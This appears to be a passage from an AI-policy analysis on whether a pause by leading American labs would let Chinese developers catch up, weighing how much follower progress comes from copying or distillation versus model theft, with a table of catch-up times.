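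This makes sense, but the estimate assumes a lot of copying. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would need a year only if about 80% of its progress came from the leader. The share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. Gan derives these shares from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so they are not independent evidence for those estimates. This table shows what happens to a six-month lead if copying matters less.

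| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| None | 6.0 months |

Nobody has measured how much China gains by copying American models. American companies take the copying seriously. Semafor cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese attempts to replicate their work. But the companies also have a commercial interest in stopping it, so their concern does not show how large the gain is.

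The design of a slowdown could also affect copying. If companies had to use all their compute for customers, they might cut prices to sell the extra capacity. Chinese developers could then buy more answers from existing American models, although they would have no newer ones to learn from. Stricter checks on customers would make this harder, but a determined buyer could avoid them by using intermediaries.

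Anthropic's delay of its next training run will not settle the question, because Chinese companies can still learn from OpenAI and Google. A better test would be whether open-weight models fall further behind in areas where every leading American company has restricted access but keep up elsewhere.

Theft could matter more than distillation. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to protect their models from a foreign government. If they race ahead without fixing this, China could obtain a superhuman model soon after they build one. If they slow down and use the time to improve security, America's lead could be larger when it matters most.
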